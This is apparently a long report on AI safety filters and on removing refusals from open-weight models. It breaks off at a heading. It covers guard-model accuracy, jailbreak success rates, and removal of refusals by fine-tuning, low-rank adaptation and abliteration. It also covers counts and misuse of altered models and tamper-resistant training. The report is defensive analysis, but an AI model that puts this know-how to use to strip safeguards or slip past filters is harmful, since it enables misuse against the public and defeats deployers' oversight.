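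This flexibility has limits. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations by asking which rules of a policy each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases when every rule stood alone. Its score fell to 2.0% when the policy had exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when it also used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

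This measure is harsh because an average case involved about six broken rules, and a single mistake made the whole answer count as wrong. A filter can miss one of the six and still correctly block the conversation. But exceptions are common in real policies. For example, a security company might allow only its own staff to ask about attack code.

The guard model did much better when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and organised the relevant parts of the policy for it. On policies with exceptions and conditions, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. These policies averaged about 29 rules, so checking each rule separately takes about 29 runs of the guard model per conversation.

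Written policies seem most useful where the fixed categories fit badly. In *SafePro* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard with a custom policy clearly beat Qwen3Guard at spotting unsafe instructions for professional work, though general chat models did better than both. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex classification tasks.

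### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless, even if it classifies nearly all requests correctly. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter catches 900 harmful requests, misses 100, and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged requests are harmful.

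If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = (h × d) ÷ [h × d + (1 − h) × f]

When h, the share of requests that are harmful, is very small, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate flags more harmless requests than harmful ones, because almost all requests are harmless. If 10% of requests were harmful, about 91% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

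The next table shows what happens to the million requests when the deployer moves the threshold or adds a second filter. The rates for the new thresholds are invented. The second filter has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
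|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Lower threshold: 98% detection, 5% false alarms | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Flag only if both filters agree | 810 | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Flag if either filter objects | 990 | 10 | 19,880 | 5% |

Requiring two filters to agree helps less than it appears to, because real filters tend to make the same mistakes. The hospital administrator's question could easily set off both. If the second filter confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 harmless requests would still be flagged, and only 21% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A second check helps most when it uses different information, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history.

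The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. Having a person review all 10,890 alarms at one minute each would take about 180 hours. A slower automatic check would cost far less. Suspending accounts after a single alarm would be a bad idea, because someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

Qwen3Guard's strict mode catches more unsafe text than its loose mode, but it also flags more safe text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on texts of about 256 words. Strict mode caught 87.9% of the unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of the safe ones, while loose mode caught 56.5% and flagged 3.6%. At these rates, if 0.1% of a service's traffic were harmful, fewer than 2% of the texts flagged in either mode would be harmful.

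A filter's alarms are correct more often on test sets than in ordinary use because test sets contain much more harmful material. In one test described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), 16.6% of 29,053 replies were unsafe. The developers' filter missed 360 of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1,482 safe ones, so about three quarters of its alarms were correct. If only 0.1% of replies were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of its alarms would be correct.

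Small test sets also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues, but the margin of error still allows a true rate of up to 1.3%. On the imaginary service, that could mean nearly 13,000 false alarms. A deployer can get a better estimate by running the filter on its own traffic for a while without blocking anything.

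### Long texts and conversations

Developers train and test guard models mostly on short texts. Chen, Wu and Hu tested them on longer inputs by placing short safe and unsafe passages among increasing amounts of harmless Wikipedia text. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe passages detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average across 15 guard models and settings.

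| Guard model | Unsafe texts detected at about 256 words | At about 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict mode | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Detection fell mainly because the harmless text diluted the harmful passage. When the researchers filled the long input with copies of the harmful passage instead, average detection fell by only 18 points. Measurements inside six guard models support this explanation. As the harmless text grew, the models gave less weight to the harmful passage when choosing a label and favored "unsafe" less strongly.

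A deployer can split a long text into pieces and check each one. With settings chosen for each length, this raised the average result for the six models by 22% across five benchmarks. Splitting the text also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a harmless document had 64 pieces and each had an independent 1% chance of setting off the filter, the document would have a 47% chance of setting it off at least once.

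Splitting doesn't work well for a conversation that becomes harmful gradually, because each message may look innocent alone. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard can read earlier messages as well as the latest one, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how risk builds up over the conversation. But a guard model that reads a very long conversation may overlook the few messages that matter. Running one check on the latest messages and another on the whole conversation would cover both cases, but it would also raise more alarms.

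### Languages other than English

In 2025, François and colleagues found that existing filters mainly covered English text in chatbots. Many newer filters support other languages, but their accuracy varies. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Alibaba's guard model with human judgements of replies to harmful prompts. The model's labels matched the human judgements for every reply in Korean, 86% of replies in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The comparison used only 50 prompts per language, and the annotators read the replies in Korean translation, so some mismatches may come from translation errors.

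Many multilingual tests are translated from English and can miss local expressions and laws. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote test cases from the AI rules of 13 jurisdictions, in the language of each. A deployer with customers in Turkey, for example, would learn more from such a test than from a translated American one, and even more from a sample of its customers' messages.

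### Inputs designed to get past a filter

High scores on public tests may not carry over to new attacks. Young gave ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 fell from 84.8% to 46.9%.

The two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts, which could have distorted the comparison. Calculated from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard's detection rate was about 90% on the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% on the harmful new ones, so the different proportions don't explain the gap. Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it.

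The new prompts were also harder to judge. Many put a request in a business or research setting, and one published example is a question about what protects an organisation against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). A trainee could ask the same question, so letting it through is not clearly a mistake. Llama Guard 3's smallest version did best on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but it also blocked more than a third of harmless prompts in the full test.

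Filters made specifically to detect jailbreaks can also flag harmless requests that are written like jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested this by rewriting harmless requests in the unusual form of a jailbreak. The commercial filter Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the real attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. GPT-5.2, a general model, caught about 90% of the attacks and flagged 16% of the imitations. The researchers think that the specialised filters react more to the form of a prompt than to what it asks for. These false alarms may be acceptable on a service whose honest customers never write this way, but they would be a nuisance on one used by security researchers. Two specialised filters were better than the general models at detecting prompt injection, however.

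An attacker can also test attacks in private against a guard model whose weights are public. A deployer can make this testing less useful by adding its own policy, changing the threshold or combining the guard model with a check that outsiders can't see.

### Cisco's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

In 2026, Cisco published attack tests of gpt-oss-safeguard in which it tested the models as chat assistants. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says they are not intended for chat, but OpenAI also tested them that way because anyone with the weights can use them as chat assistants.

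| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

In Cisco's overall figures, the gpt-oss-safeguard models did worse than the standard model of the same size every time, though Cisco describes their benefits as mixed. A deployer should therefore not replace its chat model with a guard model to get safer answers. The results do not show how well gpt-oss-safeguard works as a filter, because Cisco never asked it to classify anything.

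Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results, and its post ends by recommending AI Defense, its own filtering product. The rates Cisco reports for gpt-oss-20b are about twice those it reported in November 2025, so the comparison within the new study is more useful than any single percentage.

### The same model with and without a filter

Running the same model on the same requests with and without a filter shows what the filter adds. WildGuard is an open guard model from the research institute Allen AI. Its developers made this comparison and, as Young reports, found that adding WildGuard as a live filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. A filter can therefore greatly reduce the success of attacks it recognises, but WildGuard classified only 41.5% of the new prompts in Young's own test correctly, so a deployer should not expect the same reduction against every attacker.

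*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two versions of an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot's hosted service, which had a filter, refused or blocked 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. On another company's servers, which ran the published weights without that filter, the model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4.0% of harmless ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean the filter stopped another 11.5% of the unsafe prompts and another 66% of the harmless ones.

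The audit can't establish that, because the set-ups also differed in whether reasoning was on, as it was in Moonshot's service but not in the other. Agarwal attributes the empty replies from Moonshot's service to its filter, but technical faults or a limit on reasoning length can also produce empty replies. An appendix also lists 44.2% for unsafe prompts without explaining how it fits with the 86.5%. The audit is a reason to test the hosted service more carefully, but it is weak evidence of the size of the filter's effect.

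### Hosted models also differ widely

Control over the server lets a provider build strong safeguards, but it doesn't guarantee them. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four hosted models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each model's safeguards. It counted an attack as successful if the same method worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

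*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding an attack against xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the areas tested, and at $24 for hacking alone. The cost for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok.

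These are estimates of effort with one set of tools. FAR.AI assumed an attacker with little skill and says an expert could find many more ways to get past the safeguards. The tests also covered each provider's safeguards as a whole, including refusal training, so they don't show how much the filters contributed. All four providers controlled access to their models, but two had much weaker protection than the others. A small company that carefully filters an open-weight model might do better than a careless provider.

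A deployer can enforce filtering with a guard model only on its own servers. Someone else can download the same main model and run it without the guard model, which leaves no filter to defeat.

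## How changing the weights removes refusals

Someone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals with a few dollars of computing and leave its other abilities nearly intact. People have published thousands of such altered models, so someone who wants one rarely has to make it. Deployers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it for an ordinary task.

### Why abilities survive

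A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it grammar, chemistry and programming. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. The research on shallow alignment found that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, so the knowledge needed to continue a harmful answer stays in the weights.

A simplified calculation shows how little has to change. Suppose the model can open its reply in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, and gives them the scores r and a. The probability of a refusal is then

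P(refusal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r − a))

Suppose a model can begin its response with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal, with score r, and one that starts an answer, with score a. If r is 4 points higher than a, the model refuses 98% of the time. If a change to the weights makes r 2 points lower than a, the model refuses 12% of the time, even if the scores for every later word of the answer stay the same. These numbers are invented, and a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but it turns scores into probabilities in the same way.

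Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model. A small model that writes faulty code will still write faulty code afterwards, but it may now do so in response to criminal requests it would have refused before.

### Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a few examples can undo refusal training. They fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then sent each model 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

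| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general. This is probably because every example trained them to make the same early choice to answer rather than refuse. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The researchers concluded that the safety training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

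OpenAI hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and let customers fine-tune it through its service. Its checks on training data missed these examples and a different set of ten that contained nothing openly harmful. Fine-tuning on the second set raised the rate to as much as 87.3%. A provider can improve such checks, but nobody checks the data someone uses to train a private copy of Llama 2.

### The arithmetic of low-rank fine-tuning

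Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves W alone, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number of trained values is

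4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

or about 0.8% of 16.8 million. The product BA is as large as W, so it can still alter every weight, but only in a restricted way, because each of its 4,096 columns is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. Removing refusals evidently does not need more freedom than that.

The method mostly saves memory. For each value it trains, the software commonly stores three more numbers, which record how the value should change now and how it has changed recently. At four bytes each, these numbers take up about 201 MB for all of W but only 1.6 MB for B and A. The original weights still have to fit in memory, and the model still has to process every example, so total memory use and computation fall by much less than 99%. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000 but the memory needed by only a factor of three.

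Low-rank fine-tuning lets one person remove most refusals from a large model. Adam Hadley, who runs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, gives an example in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. Fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Companies use the same technique to adapt models to ordinary work, so finding it on someone's computer doesn't show what they intend to do.

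### Removing one direction

Someone can also edit the weights directly, without training the model on harmful answers. This works because of how the model represents requests in its activations, the intermediate values it computes. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but if a layer had only two, we could plot each request as a point on a sheet of paper.

Suppose a model represents each request as a point, where the horizontal position reflects the subject of the request and the vertical position reflects how strongly the model leans towards refusing. A question about how locks work might be at (7, 1), and a request for help with a burglary at (7, 6). The model refuses when the second number is high. If someone changes the weights so that the second number is always 0, both requests move to (7, 0). The model still has the information that both requests concern locks, but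 it has lost the signal that made it refuse the burglary request.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusals depended largely on one direction in the activations. When the researchers removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the direction causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

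An edit to the weights can make the removal permanent. Abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", is the common name for removing refusals by editing out the part of a model's activations that produces them. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. They tested edited models on 159 harmful requests:

| Model | Attack success rate, original model | Edited model, standard system prompt | Edited model, no system prompt |
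|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited models still refused most requests when given Llama 2's standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Anyone with the weights can delete that prompt, so the last column is the better guide to what they could do.

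The edited models kept nearly all their measured abilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points on a general knowledge test and by −0.7 to +1.5 on maths word problems. This is partly because removing one direction from a layer with 4,096 activations leaves 4,095 others. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

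Hadley warns that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the results are less certain for the largest models. Researchers have nevertheless removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

### Later evidence about refusal

Refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

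At a similarity of 0.5, the angle between two directions is 60 degrees. Removing one of them shortens an arrow along the other to

√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

of its original length. An edit aimed at one kind of refusal could therefore leave much of the signal for another. The experiments agree with this, since parts of the refusal behaviour remained after the researchers removed a direction. But adding any of the directions had a similar effect, making the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones as well. The researchers explain this as a shared core of refusal with additional parts for each category.

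*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two other findings. Refusal can depend on families of directions, some of which interact nonlinearly. Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model that no longer refuses may still represent the request as harmful.

These findings complicate the explanation, but they do not show that current models are hard to alter. An edit can target several directions, and fine-tuning does not require knowing where in the model refusals originate.

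### How TamperBench works

The experiments described so far used different models, requests and graders. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways:

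- Two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, one changing all the weights and one using low-rank adaptation.
- Three kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data, including a multilingual one.
- Three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts.
- One attack that changes the model's internal values as it runs and leaves the weights alone.

Abliteration was not among the nine, so the study does not measure it.

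The success of fine-tuning depends on settings such as how strongly each example changes the weights. A model might withstand one combination of settings and fail under another, so the researchers ran 40 search trials for each of the 189 pairs of model and method, or 7,560 trials in total. They kept the most harmful result for each pair, much as a determined attacker would.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the score depends on how specific and how convincing the reply is:

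score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and the other two ratings also run from 0 to 1. A convincing but slightly vague answer might get 1.0 for being convincing and 0.5 for being specific, for a score of 0.75. A model's average score therefore depends on both how many requests it answered and how good the answers were. An average of 0.75 could mean that it answered every request with a score of 0.75, or that it answered three quarters of them perfectly and refused the rest.

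Hossain and colleagues accepted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 59% could fall to about 53%. The limit matters because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it agrees to everything but is of little use to anyone. When the researchers ignored the limit and looked only for harmful replies, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model looked very harmful on StrongREJECT, but a model that damaged would probably give an attacker poor help.

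The test of ability used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, but it seems to have been a reasonable stand-in for broader tests. In 79% to 89% of cases, a model that lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro also lost at least 10% on tests of conversation, maths, coding and following instructions.

### What happened to the 21 models

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including the five with added defences. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Averages across all 21 models show little difference between the main methods:

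| Kind of tampering | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, most effective form | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful low-rank fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, second form | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, third form | 0.76 |
| Harmful multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |

Low-rank fine-tuning scored only 0.01 lower than fine-tuning all the weights, so an attacker loses very little by using the method that needs less computing power. The attack on internal values had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

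A model's final score depends partly on how weak its refusals were before tampering. Mistral 7B's chat version scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so its final score of 0.90 only partly reflects the damage done by tampering. The value of ordinary post-training is also unclear. The finished Qwen3 models generally ended with lower scores than the versions without that training, while the Llama 3 models did the opposite.

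Of the five defended models, the one trained with a method called TAR did best. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama 3 8B. But its MMLU-Pro score was 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and a more flexible grader raised its score to 24%. Because the 10% limit compares each model with its own starting point, a model already weakened by its defence can pass while being much less capable than the original.

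The exact scores depend on the grader. The figures above come from GPT-4o mini following StrongREJECT's instructions. Across the malicious attacks, a second grader gave the undefended Llama 3 8B an average of 0.76, compared with 0.85 from GPT-4o mini, and gave the TAR version only 0.41. A threshold of 0.74 therefore doesn't work well for every grader. The second grader's scores also suggest that TAR may have helped more than the main result implies, but they still show large harmful effects in most models.

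In a preliminary test, the two larger models were no more resistant to harmful low-rank fine-tuning than their smaller counterparts. After the fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model.

### Losing safeguards by accident

A deployer can lose safeguards without anyone attacking the model. Qi and colleagues' 2023 study also fine-tuned its two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and questions. The share of test replies with the worst harmfulness score rose every time:

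| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

New training may overwrite part of what the model learned from refusal training. The examples also train it to help every time, which makes it less likely to refuse. Refusals were lost more consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, so a company that checked its new model with a few questions about violence could miss the problem.

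Newer models show the same effect. In TamperBench, the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model had an average score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 probably overstates the effect of a typical company's fine-tuning, because the researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage.

Accidental loss of refusals is easier to deal with, because the deployer wants the safeguards to work. The deployer can compare the model's responses to the same harmful requests before and after training, and can add examples of refusals to the training data. In the 2023 study, adding 250 safety examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after Alpaca training from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed above the original 5.5%. A separate input or output filter also helps, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the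 filter.

Some training defences may also be good enough to protect a model from harmful data included by accident. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, as might happen if a company failed to clean its data. A defence called Booster, once tuned for that attack, cut Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, scores were still 0.82 or higher with every configuration of the two defences they tuned.

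In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain calls for more rigorous assessment when governments buy models for services such as health care and education. Assessing the developer's original model would not be enough if the service later fine-tunes it.

### How common altered models are

Three sources give counts of the deliberately altered models on Hugging Face. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, gives a figure for May 2026, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives one for July. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, published another in September. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examine the models more closely.

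| Reported by | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Repositories of safety-modified models |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Models published from January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Michigan Public | More than 6,000 | Abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | Models with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards |
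| NCITE | More than 5,000 | Abliterated models, up from none in 2023 |

The counts differ because some include only abliterated models while others also include fine-tuned ones, and because one altered model can have many copies. Most copies in the 10a Labs study are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. None of the figures measures how many people use the models.

People began publishing altered models faster in November 2025, after someone released a program that automates the removal of refusals. The work had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. According to 10a Labs, the rate rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338.

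About 61% of the more than 1,000 producers that 10a Labs identified had released only one altered model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. Hugging Face could therefore affect many copies by acting against a few accounts, but this would not recall files people had already downloaded. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the site with its 936 listings, and 10a Labs says copies of those models still circulate.

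Tech Against Terrorism (2026) favours acting where models are distributed and evaluated over banning open models. Hugging Face's current policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similarly described models still available a month later.

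The labels on altered models are not always accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Someone who buys or downloads an altered model may therefore get one that still refuses about a quarter of such requests. But Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

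### Who uses them

People who run an altered model privately leave no record with a provider, so the best evidence of how they use it comes from what they publish. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such a model. About 37% were general chatbots, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up about 16% each. Others were for sexual role-play or fiction.

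The researchers classified 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their stated purpose was something like hacking, fraud or writing malware. They called the other 1,232 ambiguous. For example, a document-processing tool might use an altered model only because the original refused to summarise court records about violent crimes. The 25% is a rough estimate because a language model made these classifications and no human checked them. It is also a share of projects, not users, and a popular chatbot may have far more users than a hundred abandoned hacking tools.

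Ease of installation seems to matter more to these projects than the number of models available. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models, around the time a widely used program for running models made several of them easy to install.

Businesses also sell altered models. One company in the 10a Labs study commissioned an altered model and sells access to it. Other people then published 73 copies of the model. Gizmodo describes a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards.

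Michigan Public reports that users of the social network X said they had made pornography with altered models, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing refusals to someone planning scam calls. It also reports that a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack. Altered models also have defensive uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks. These examples do not show how common each motive is.

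### A pilot test of terrorist misuse

Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel reports a test by Tech Against Terrorism of what help models would give a terrorist. The group sent single prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some were written as if from a researcher.

Two of the open-weight models were publicly available versions with their safety training removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals, and about a third gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

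Many models gave such help without being altered. The average compliance rate for the same technical request rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research. In another 15% of replies, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Hadley found no clear divide between open and closed models, and Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 were the safest in the test.

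The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, and it tested two altered models, which are too few to represent thousands. It tested replies, not real attacks. Tech Against Terrorism separately records more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, but that count covers all AI tools, and Hadley does not say how many involved a model with its refusals removed.

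## Training methods meant to survive public release

A developer can try to make a model's safeguards survive release either by making refusals harder to remove or by keeping the model from learning dangerous material. In tests, the second method has withstood more fine-tuning, but it works only for knowledge and fails when someone puts the missing facts in the prompt.

Once someone has removed a model's refusals, it will explain how viruses become more infectious if it learned this in training. A model that never learned virology may answer just as readily, but its answer will probably be vague or wrong. Anyone who wants a better one has to find suitable texts and train the model on them.

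### Defences added to a finished model

Circuit breaking disrupts what a model computes when it handles harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that trains adapters at several layers. The training aims to keep activations for harmless text unchanged and to make those for harmful text at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use the information.

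Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. A common method called RMU pushes the activations for the unwanted subject towards a random direction and keeps those for other subjects in place. The knowledge seems to survive this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU to suppress medical knowledge and then fine-tuned the models on medical text, and the models' errors on such text fell steeply almost at once.

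Neither method checks during training what the model will do after someone changes it. Training against simulated tampering does.

### One round of tamper-resistant training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out the general objective. In simplified form, training minimises

L(θ) = average of H(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A + λ × U(θ)

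Here θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attack. H measures how harmful the attacked model is, U measures how much useful ability the unattacked model has lost, and λ sets how much that loss counts.

TAR, the method that did best among the defended models in TamperBench, works this way. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The software picks some harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and some ordinary text.
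2. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for a few steps.
3. It measures how strongly the altered copy prefers the harmful answers to the refusals. This gives H.
4. It measures how well the original model predicts the ordinary text and how far its activations have drifted from their starting values. This gives U.
5. It adjusts the original weights to make the total slightly smaller, throws the copy away and starts again.

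Suppose H is 0.8 and U is 0.1, and a change to the weights would lower H to 0.5 and raise U to 0.3. If λ is 1, the total falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so training favours the change. If λ is 2, the total rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so training avoids it. In choosing λ, the developer has to decide how much ability to give up for resistance.

Running an attack in every round takes a lot of compute, so the simulated attacks are short. Kuo and colleagues used 4 to 16 steps, while a real attacker can run thousands.

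A related method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_harm and g_useful be the gradients for harmful and useful tasks, meaning the directions in which the model's errors on each would grow fastest. Fine-tuning on harmful answers moves the weights against g_harm. A small step of size η then changes the error on useful tasks by about

−η × (g_harm · g_useful)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for all other tasks point in opposite directions. Each training step that improves the model's harmful answers therefore raises its loss on those other tasks.

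### How much fine-tuning these defences withstand

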